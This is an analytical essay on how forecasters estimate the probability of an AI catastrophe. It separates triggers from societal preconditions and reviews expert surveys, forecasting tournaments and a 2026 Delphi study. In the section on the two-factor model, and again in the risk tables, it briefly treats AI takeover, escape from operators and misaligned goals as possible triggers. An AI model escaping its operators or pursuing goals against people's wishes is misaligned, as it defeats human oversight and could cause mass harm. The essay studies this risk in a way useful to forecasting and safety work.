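# Separating triggers from preconditions in estimates of AI catastrophe probability

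## What triggers and preconditions are, and how a forecast can treat them

Researchers, forecasters and company heads often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will lead to a catastrophe. These catastrophes range from mass deaths to human extinction, and include takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Published estimates run from well under 1% to above 95%. Each estimate depends on how often the forecaster thinks something will go badly wrong with AI and how likely they think society is to let it grow into a catastrophe. Two forecasters who agree about how often AI will go wrong can report very different numbers because they disagree about how well society will cope. They can also report the same number while disagreeing about both.

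A trigger, which some writers call the ignition or the catalyst, is the event that starts a possible catastrophe, such as an attack, an accident or an AI system acting against its operators. A precondition, which some writers call fuel, is a lasting state of the world that determines whether a trigger grows into a catastrophe. Suppose someone drops a lit cigarette at the edge of a wood. It goes out if the past month was wet, but the wood burns if the month was dry, the brush is dead and the nearest fire engine is an hour away. The cigarette is the trigger, and the dry brush and the distant fire engine are preconditions.

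An attacker might use an AI system to find flaws in the software that controls a power grid, then cut off a region's electricity. The attack is the trigger. Whether it causes a week of disruption or mass casualties depends on whether the operators can still run the grid by hand and how many days of generator fuel the hospitals hold.

Societal resilience is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Vulnerability is how likely a society is to suffer catastrophic harm once a trigger has occurred. More resilience means less vulnerability, but vulnerability also depends on the trigger. For example, hospitals with a week of generator fuel can keep running through a three-day blackout but may not last through a month-long one.

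### Revolutions and accidents

The political scientist Harry Eckstein drew much the same line in the early 1960s for revolutions and civil wars, which he called internal wars. Historians had blamed the French Revolution on philosophers, taxes, bread prices and the weakness of Louis XVI, among other things, and most of their facts were sound. In a chapter of *Social Science Research and National Security* (1963), by Pool, Coale and colleagues, Eckstein pointed out that many of these explanations are compatible. Some concern precipitants, the events that start a war, and others concern preconditions, the circumstances that allow such events to start one. He compared this to a cigarette lighter, in which turning the flintwheel produces a flame only because of how the rest of the lighter is built.

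Eckstein thought policy-makers should care mostly about preconditions, because precipitants, such as a careless ruler or a bad harvest, are one-off events that nobody can foresee or undo. He made an exception for economic setbacks, which precede internal wars often enough and work slowly enough that a government can treat them as a warning. His better-known article, *On the Etiology of Internal Wars* (1965), repeated this advice and also called for study of the obstacles to internal war, which are close to what writers on AI now call resilience.

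The distinction between triggers and preconditions is less firm than the lighter example suggests. Eckstein counted the conditions behind the Paris bread shortages among the preconditions of 1789, but he also gave a bad harvest as an example of a precipitant, and France had a bad harvest in 1788. Whether something is a trigger or a precondition depends partly on the time span considered. His reason for preferring preconditions also applies only partly to AI, because a developer can test an AI system for dangerous abilities before releasing it, while nobody could inspect the weather of 1788 in advance.

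The psychologist James Reason drew a similar distinction from the study of accidents. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) described active failures as the slips and violations of people in direct contact with a system, and wrote that their effect is usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, builders and managers, and may lie dormant for years. At Chernobyl the operators switched off one safety system after another, which Reason called the "immediate trigger" of the explosion. He favoured work on latent conditions, which he compared to draining a swamp instead of swatting mosquitoes one by one. People can find and fix latent conditions before an accident, while the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee.

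Reason added that latent conditions both leave long-lasting holes in a system's defences and create the time pressure, fatigue and understaffing that lead people to make errors. A precondition can therefore raise the number of triggers as well as the damage each one does, which complicates any attempt to separate the two. For example, a government that has neglected its cyber-security agency may attract more attacks and also contain fewer of them.

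### The risk equation

General risk analysis has a formula for this kind of breakdown, and Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, brought it to AI:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard means a source of danger, taking into account both how severe and how common it is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into its path, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage when it reaches them. In one of their examples, the owner of a chemical plant can switch to less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) or give workers protective clothing (less vulnerability).

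Hendrycks and Mazeika call the formula "notional" and say that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so readers aren't meant to score the plant's hazard and exposure and multiply them. The sign means that the effect of changing one factor depends on the others. For example, moving the plant away from the town does a lot of good if the chemicals are deadly and none if they are harmless.

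A longer version divides the product by a fourth term, the ability to cope with or recover from an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika remark that if people lose control of a strong AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, which makes the risk limitless. They say the same of any existential risk, since by definition nobody recovers from one. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't help compare risks, because every risk that involves division by zero comes out equally infinite. Probabilities avoid this problem because they can't exceed 1.

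Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a reason to distrust a neat split between triggers and preconditions. Older methods of hazard analysis looked for a root cause that set off a chain of events, and missed feedback loops, multiple causes and circular causes. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed to a failure than to pick out the one responsible. This is a good objection to calling the trigger *the* cause of a disaster. It has less force against separating triggers from preconditions to organize a probability estimate. That use only requires a definition of the trigger clear enough for observers to agree on whether one has happened.

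### A model with two factors

To do arithmetic one has to assume more than Hendrycks and Mazeika did. Suppose triggers arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of r per year, and that each becomes a catastrophe with probability v, the vulnerability. Catastrophes then arrive at rate r × v. The chance of getting through T years without one is exp(−rvT), so the chance of at least one is

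P = 1 − exp(−r v T)

If r = 0.2 (one trigger every five years on average), v = 0.05 and T = 10, a decade brings two triggers on average, each with a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, and P is 9.5%. These numbers, like all the others put into the formula below, are illustrations, not estimates. Halving either the rate of triggers or the vulnerability lowers P to 4.9%, because r and v enter the formula only as a product. Which of the two is easier to halve is a separate question.

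The same symmetry means that a reported probability is poor evidence of what its owner believes. Here are three people who would all report 9.5% for the decade:

| Triggers per year (r) | Vulnerability (v) | Triggers expected in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Someone with the beliefs in the top row expects a steady run of AI incidents, nearly all of which society contains, so ten years without one would show that those beliefs were badly wrong. Someone with the beliefs in the bottom row sees an 82% chance of no trigger in the decade and an even chance that society fails to contain the first one, so ten quiet years should do little to reassure that person.

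The formula also treats v as constant, but it may change. If v rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.15 over the ten years, perhaps because AI's own effects weaken society, it averages 0.10 and P is 18%. A forecaster who measured vulnerability accurately in the first year and assumed it would stay constant would report 9.5%, about half the true figure.

The value of v depends on which event the forecaster treats as the trigger. If the trigger is an AI system's attempt to escape its operators, v may be small, since people can notice the attempt and shut the system down. If the trigger is the moment when a system far more capable than people has already escaped, v may be close to 1. Hendrycks and Mazeika had this case in mind when they set the ability to cope at zero. P then depends almost entirely on r, and society's preconditions matter only through their effect on how often such escapes happen.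 Two forecasters can therefore agree about every event and still give very different vulnerabilities, because one of them chose a later event as the trigger.

### Fixed, averaged, varied

A forecaster can handle resilience in three ways. The first is to hold it fixed by assuming one stated level and giving the probability for that level, such as "9.5% if defences stay as they are today". The second is to average over it by weighting all the levels society might have by how likely they seem, then reporting a single number. Most people who answer a question like "what is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100?" do this, usually without saying so and perhaps without noticing. The third is to vary it by giving a separate number for each of several levels.

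Suppose a forecaster keeps r at 0.2 and T at 10, and thinks v is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09. The chance of catastrophe over the decade is 2% in the sturdy world, where v is 0.01, and 16% in the fragile world, where v is 0.09. The average is about 9%, which matches neither world. A forecaster who is sure that v is 0.05 gets nearly the same figure, 9.5%. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell which forecaster produced it, or that the first forecaster thinks the risk may differ eightfold with the state of society's defences.

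An averaged probability is enough for someone pricing insurance or settling a bet. The breakdown matters to people who can change v or could find out what it is. They can't tell from an averaged 9% that a study of society's defences might move the estimate to 2% or 16%.

Experience is a slow way to learn whether the world is sturdy or fragile. After society contains one trigger, the forecaster above should raise the probability of living in the sturdy world from 50% to only 52%, since society would contain 91% of triggers even in the fragile world. After ten contained triggers, the probability rises to 70%. At one trigger every five years, reaching ten would take half a century.

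A fixed forecast also has a weakness, because readers forget the assumption behind it. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe "if nothing changes" can be honest and useful but still be far from the forecaster's overall estimate, because things usually change.

### What p(doom) leaves open

The best-known form of averaged forecast is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term began as shorthand among readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum, and spread to newspapers in 2023. Different speakers mean different things by it. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of these meanings: the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that people die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly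 human abilities across the board) or superintelligence (AI far beyond them). These probabilities could be very different, and arguments that bear on one may be irrelevant to another.

People also differ on what counts as doom. A commenter on King's post imagined two people who both think humans will very likely lose control of the future without dying out. One says 90%, counting that loss as doom, and the other says 5%, counting only extinction. They appear to disagree about the facts even though they agree that this outcome is very likely.

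Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, has also asked people to stop exchanging these numbers. The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons. He says that most people have no training in giving calibrated probabilities, and that the number works socially as a kind of "astrological sign". Two other reasons directly concern triggers and preconditions. He wants "action-conditional doom", the probability given what people do about the danger, and he notes that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world, as the three believers in 9.5% did.

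As a partial fix, the LessWrong member who posted Yudkowsky's thread suggested that people at least separate the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the probability all things considered. The member wrote that how hard the problem is and how competently humanity will handle it "seem like fairly different questions". In the terms used above, the first probability is a fixed forecast and the second is an averaged one.

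One commenter objected that developers will not build superintelligence with present techniques, so the fixed number may drastically overstate the risk, and that people will keep quoting it as if it were a prediction. Another defended asking for the probability of takeover, and thought it would be crazy never to give a bottom line when discussing that risk. But this commenter said the numbers most worth discussing are probabilities of a bad outcome given particular facts about the AI systems and a particular strategy for reducing the risk. That amounts to a varied forecast, and it seems the better position. The overall number is worth having, but somebody deciding what to do needs the conditional probabilities used to calculate it.

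### Conditional forecasts and causal claims

Each number in a varied forecast is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that something else is true. Suppose forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 4% if institutions respond well and at 16% if they respond badly. We can't conclude that improving institutions would cut the risk by 12 points, because the worlds in which institutions respond well may also differ from the others in ways that affect the risk.

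Statisticians distinguish P(A|B), the probability of A once one learns that B is true, from P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if someone intervenes to make B true. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of it are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. The post criticizes futarchy, a proposal to base decisions on betting markets whose bets count only if a given decision goes ahead. In such a market on the chance of nuclear war if Donald Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would consider the danger of the no-fly zone, but also what they could infer from the order about Trump's mood and what else he might then do.

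When one event predicts another without causing it, the reason is often a common cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an invented case in which Kim Jong-Un's hold on power affects both whether Hillary Clinton wins an election and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack. Bettors would be right to treat her victory as evidence about an attack, even though electing her would not cause one.

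For AI, the speed of progress is an obvious candidate for a common cause. Say progress is equally likely to be slow, with r = 0.1, or fast, with r = 0.3, and that v is 0.03 under strong institutions and 0.07 under weak ones. Slow progress gives governments time to prepare, so strong institutions might appear in 80% of slow worlds and only 20% of fast ones. But the connection could also run the other way. Frequent triggers might include a warning shot, a smaller AI disaster that leads society to change course, and then strong institutions would be commoner in the fast worlds. Over ten years the chances of catastrophe are:

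| Where strong institutions appear | With strong institutions | With weak institutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in slow worlds (80% of slow, 20% of fast) | 4.1% | 16.5% | 12.4 points |
| Mostly in fast worlds (20% of slow, 80% of fast) | 7.5% | 9.2% | 1.7 points |
| Someone sets them, whatever the speed | 5.8% | 12.9% | 7.1 points |

The bottom row shows the causal effect, which is 7.1 points in every version because institutions affect the risk in the same way in each. Conditional forecasts overstate this effect by three quarters if strong institutions tend to come with slow progress, and understate it by more than half if they tend to come after trouble. A reader who has no idea why institutions turn out strong or weak cannot tell whether a conditional forecast is too high or too low as an estimate of the effect.

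The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, thinks the problem is manageable. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that conditional and causal estimates in a decision market differ only when the people deciding use information that the market prices lack. He suggests there and in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* letting insiders trade, announcing the timing of the decision just before making it, or making some decisions at random. Dynomight would keep conditional markets but treat them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically.

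Hanson's remedies suit a board deciding next week whether to dismiss its chief executive. They are much harder to apply to societal resilience, which grows or declines over years through the choices of thousands of people, and which no government will assign at random. A simpler but less reliable method is to ask forecasters how the risk would change if institutions improved for reasons unrelated to how fast AI progressed or how dangerous it proved.

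## Expert surveys and tournaments that ask for one probability

Much of what people quote about expert opinion on AI catastrophe comes from a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers and a 2022 tournament in which experts argued with superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants in both gave a single probability and decided for themselves how well society would cope, so the headline numbers are averaged forecasts.

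### The AI Impacts survey

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and offered them $50 each. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

Three of the questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and nobody saw more than one of them. They differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a deadline. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results:

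| Stated cause | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The medians in the first two rows are inconsistent. If people fail to control AI and it wipes them out, then AI advances have wiped them out, so the second outcome can't be likelier than the first. Yet its median was twice as high, and the 2022 round produced the same two medians. Naming a specific failure probably made the outcome easier to picture. The second wording is also the only one that mentions people's ability to do anything about AI, although "inability to control" could mean a technical failure, an institutional one or both.

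For another question, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That mean is well below 16.2%, even though assuming that such powerful AI exists should, if anything, raise the danger. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of them good or neutral, may have lowered the answer.

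AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but only "for the purposes of this question", which was when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note in the 2025 journal version of the paper that even the companion question about automating every human job came without the instruction. The extinction questions didn't include it either. If they had, the answers would have been partly fixed forecasts, made for a world without a great war or a general collapse. Some respondents may still have kept the assumption in mind when they answered the extinction questions.

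AI Impacts came closest to varying a precondition when it asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic for humanity, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. That assumption makes it a question about an intervention, which is what somebody choosing a policy needs. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. But respondents didn't have to give a probability of disaster for any of these speeds. Those who preferred slower progress might have expected fewer triggers or better-prepared institutions, and the answers don't show which.

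In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in reply to the forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon". Researchers have kept using the 2023 figures as a benchmark. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares them with the views of an audience at Harvard, whose mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. The organisers had adapted the first of the three extinction questions and added a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded". This encourages people to imagine that nobody gets in AI's way, which moves the question towards a fixed forecast. The gap can't all be attributed to the wording, because the audience also chose to attend and answered more than two years later, after much further progress in AI.

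### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to elicit and improve predictions, recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of experts or superforecasters, and later debated the other group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the typical effort at dozens of hours, far more than people spend on a survey.

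A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these median forecasts for events caused by AI:

| Event and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
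| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The extinction question asked how likely AI was to cause extinction by each date. It didn't mention governments, regulation or defences, so forecasters had to supply their own assumptions about them. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so on the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting the other forecasters' answers. This gave forecasters a reason to guess what others assumed about society's defences, but no reason to check whether those assumptions were right.

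Two people who agree about triggers could still give answers as far apart as the superforecasters' and experts' medians in this table. Suppose both expect four serious AI triggers by 2100. If one thinks each has a 0.54% chance of growing into a catastrophe, the formula from the previous section gives 2.1%, roughly the superforecasters' median. If the other thinks the chance is 3.2%, it gives 12%, roughly the experts' median. Two people who agree on 0.54% could produce the same two answers if one expected four triggers and the other expected 24.

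The two levels of severity do allow one crude separation. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives the chance that a catastrophe, if one occurs, goes on to kill nearly everyone. By 2100 this is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any individual believed. The groups differed much more on the probability of the catastrophe itself, so most of their disagreement was about what happens before a tenth of humanity is dead. Within that stage, the figures do not separate the trigger from society's failure to contain it.

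### What the forecasters had in mind

Each team wrote up its members' arguments, which covered preconditions as well as triggers. Some concerned whether advanced AI would arrive in time and have harmful goals. Others concerned how people would respond. Sceptics wrote that humans would defend themselves, that AI might improve security as well as weaken it, and that regulation would reduce the risk. Forecasters who were more worried expected regulation to fail and thought people would struggle to stay in control if AI advanced suddenly.

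One of the disputes affects both factors. Some forecasters thought people would avoid giving AI control of critical systems because it would look too risky, while others thought the large gain in efficiency would persuade them. If an electricity company hands its control room to an AI system, a trigger can occur in one more place, and after a few years there may be nobody left who can run the grid by hand. A forecaster who changed their mind about this would change both r and v, but the tournament would have recorded only the new total.

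There is some indirect evidence that beliefs about resilience drove the answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, suggested that this may be because people differ in how fragile they think the world is and in whether they expect regulators to respond well, whatever the danger. A low opinion of society's defences would raise all three estimates, but so would a habit of giving high numbers for unlikely events. The correlation alone can't distinguish these two explanations. Asking each forecaster how often society would contain a given trigger might have distinguished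 them.

After the tournament, the organisers asked some conditional questions. For one, they asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction in the main tournament. Among AI experts, it was 6%, compared with 2%. These questions specify one fact about AI's abilities, but the answers still average over different levels of resilience.

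The wording of the follow-up question may also explain part of the increases. As Hadshar quotes it, the question asked for the probability of human extinction without naming AI as the cause. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts across all fields. If respondents took the follow-up literally, assuming that AGI had arrived may have made little difference to their answers.

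### What later panels ask

The institute now runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. Its ninth round, in May and June 2026, repeated the tournament's definition of catastrophe but asked for separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

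The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The two estimates assume different AI abilities and average over everything else. But the forecasters expected other things to change too, and optimists and pessimists alike wrote that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. So rapid progress might make triggers five times as frequent and leave society no more vulnerable, or it might make them two and a half times as frequent and double the vulnerability. The overall probability could help someone decide whether to slow AI down, but it is of little use in deciding whether to buy more generators for hospitals.

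In the same round, the institute also asked about something closer to a trigger, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress.

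Any catastrophe on that scale is also a major harm event, so dividing the probability of a catastrophe by the probability of a harm event gives a rough estimate of vulnerability, the chance that a world with at least one harm event by 2050 also suffers a catastrophe. The estimate is 1.6% for slow progress and 8% for rapid progress. Both use the same 62% probability of a harm event, which is an average over speeds. If faster progress makes harm events more common, 1.6% is too low and 8% is too high, and the two vulnerabilities are closer together than these estimates imply. The method is crude, but it suggests that experts expect society to contain the great majority of these events.

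The panel also forecasts some preconditions directly. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Assuming rapid AI progress, they gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040. The report gives no estimate of how either event would change the risk of catastrophe. A 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts also focused on institutions, and its respondents feared that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

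The Forecasting Research Institute and METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a small pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted effects on society conditional on hypothetical results in AI research. Like the panel's speed scenarios, the pilot varied what AI can do and left forecasters to judge for themselves how strong institutions would be.

Experts and superforecasters now give similar forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Later timelines may have been one reason the tournament's superforecasters were much less worried than its experts,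 but any large gap in risk estimates that remains between such groups must come mostly from what they think happens after AGI arrives.

### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use any of these figures. They don't object to forecasting as research. But they think a government must justify restricting people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, and that a forecaster's number can't justify such restrictions.

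An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's accident risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable record. Asteroids have never caused human extinction either, but astronomers can use physics and thousands of small impacts to calculate how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a theory of AI development and governance that would allow a similar calculation. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, which varied widely in the tournament. A quarter of AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

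A good track record doesn't settle whom to believe, because ordinary questions barely test how well a forecaster handles very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another, if the two forecasters answer different sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1.

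Those figures are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the sets of questions outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. Some 1,000 of these would concern events with true probabilities below 1%, of which about five would happen, while the second forecaster's answers would imply ten. An examiner could therefore skip the other 99,000 and ask only about rare events. This test is feasible and would catch people who habitually exaggerate small risks. It would not show that someone good at predicting rare floods or bank failures is also good at predicting extinction, so the objection about missing records still stands.

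Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The tournament gives this some support. 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and concern about AI extinction is common in that movement. But forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model scored 33% on one set of the test's problems. People who underestimate how fast AI is improving may also underestimate its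 dangers.

Even if most of this is right, comparisons between conditional forecasts can still be useful, but whether to compare ratios or differences depends on the kind of error forecasters make. Suppose the panel's experts exaggerate every risk tenfold. Then their 2% and 10% should be 0.2% and 1%. The second risk is still five times the first, but the gap between them shrinks from 8 percentage points to 0.8. If the experts instead add 1.9 percentage points to every answer out of caution, the true figures are 0.1% and 8.1%. The gap is still 8 points, but the second risk is 81 times the first.

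The tournament's follow-up gives a little evidence on this. Superforecasters' and AI experts' initial estimates differed almost ninefold, but when they assumed AGI, their estimates rose by factors of 4.4 and 3, respectively. The two groups seem to use different scales but see a similar effect. When they instead assumed that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, the factors were 4.4 and 1.5, which are much less alike. Both comparisons are also weakened because the follow-up didn't name AI as the cause.

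Small effects deserve particular suspicion. In the AI Impacts survey, a change of wording that should have lowered the median doubled it. Grace and colleagues cite a far more extreme case from the tournament's researchers, in which college graduates' estimates of AI extinction differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's wording. The panel's factor of five is too large to dismiss as a wording effect like the one in the AI Impacts survey. But people who see "slow" and "rapid" side by side may feel they ought to give different answers. They also have no past cases to help them estimate either the risk itself or how it changes with the speed of AI development.

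The comparison is still more useful to a government than either probability alone, because the forecasters gave a reason for the difference. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the tournament that such contests are "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts", and wanted organisers to measure more than accuracy. A factor of five doesn't justify a law by itself, but officials can investigate the forecasters' reason for it, that institutions need time to adapt, without trusting anybody's probability. They can find out how long a regulator takes to approve an emergency rule, or a hospital to replace its software, and compare that with how quickly AI systems are changing.

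## The 2026 MIT Delphi study: the same risks with and without mitigation

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel showed how estimates of risk change with the speed of AI progress. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied how such estimates change with efforts to reduce the risk. They asked 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries how likely each of 24 risks was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030, both if nobody adds new safeguards and if companies and governments make a reasonable effort. The two scenarios differ in effort, which can go into preventing triggers as well as making society sturdier.

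### How the study worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity gives experts less reason to defer to a famous colleague, and reading the comments clears up disagreements that come only from misunderstood definitions. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Even after the third round, experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

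Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This selection probably raised the risk estimates, because people may worry most about their own subject. Specialists also gave higher estimates than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, blackouts across several countries, or a global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, which led the study, told experts to classify an outcome by its most severe harm, so a loss of more than $100 billion in which nobody died counted the same as more than a million deaths.

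The tournament set a far higher threshold, about 800 million deaths, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel classed $100 billion of damage as only a major harm event. Some events that the MIT study counts as catastrophes would therefore count elsewhere as shocks that society had absorbed.

The question also covered total harm over five years rather than harm from a single event, and some experts added up the years. Experts commenting on fraud and on cyberattacks put the threshold at $20 billion a year and argued that losses already exceed it. Another expert pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would also count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Losses like these build up without a trigger, so the formula from the first section can't describe them.

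### The results in both scenarios

In the Business as Usual scenario, companies and governments carry on as they do now, without new measures aimed specifically at AI risk. In the Pragmatic Mitigations scenario, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line, so the comparison between scenarios is more informative than the count of 18.

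The table gives the chance of catastrophic harm for seven of the risks. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site, and the rest come from the paper.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the AI's own goals) | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
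| Weapons and cyberattacks (people deliberately using AI to attack) | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's) | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI) | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

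Inequality and unemployment, the fifth risk to stay above 10%, ended at 11%.

The risks rank differently in the two scenarios. Under business as usual, competitive dynamics had an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates this average by weighting each level of harm by its probability, so a risk that is likely to cause moderate harm can rank high. False information, for example, came fifth with only a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics drops to 7%, well below the chances for environmental harm, inequality and power centralization. The choice of which risks to work on therefore depends on whether the goal is to reduce the largest risks today or those that would remain after a reasonable mitigation effort.

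### Whether a bigger fall means an easier problem

Saeri and colleagues caution against concluding that races between developers are easier to stop than concentrated power. Several of the largest falls were in risks that started high, and a risk at 21% has more room to fall (they call this headroom) than one at 11%. Work on some risks may also be under way already. Their data can't separate these explanations from a belief that some risks are more tractable.

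Headroom doesn't fully explain why some risks fell more than others, because four of the risks in the table started at nearly the same level. Power centralization, environmental harm, misalignment and competitive dynamics were all between 16.6% and 18% under business as usual, and fell to 11%, 12%, 9% and 7% respectively with mitigation. Some of this spread may be noise. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, and the 95% interval for competitive dynamics under business as usual runs from 12% to 22%. When all 272 experts could name the three risks that concerned them most, environmental harm wasn't among the five most common answers. One expert noticed a shift of about five points between the scenarios and wondered how much of it came from a preference for round numbers.

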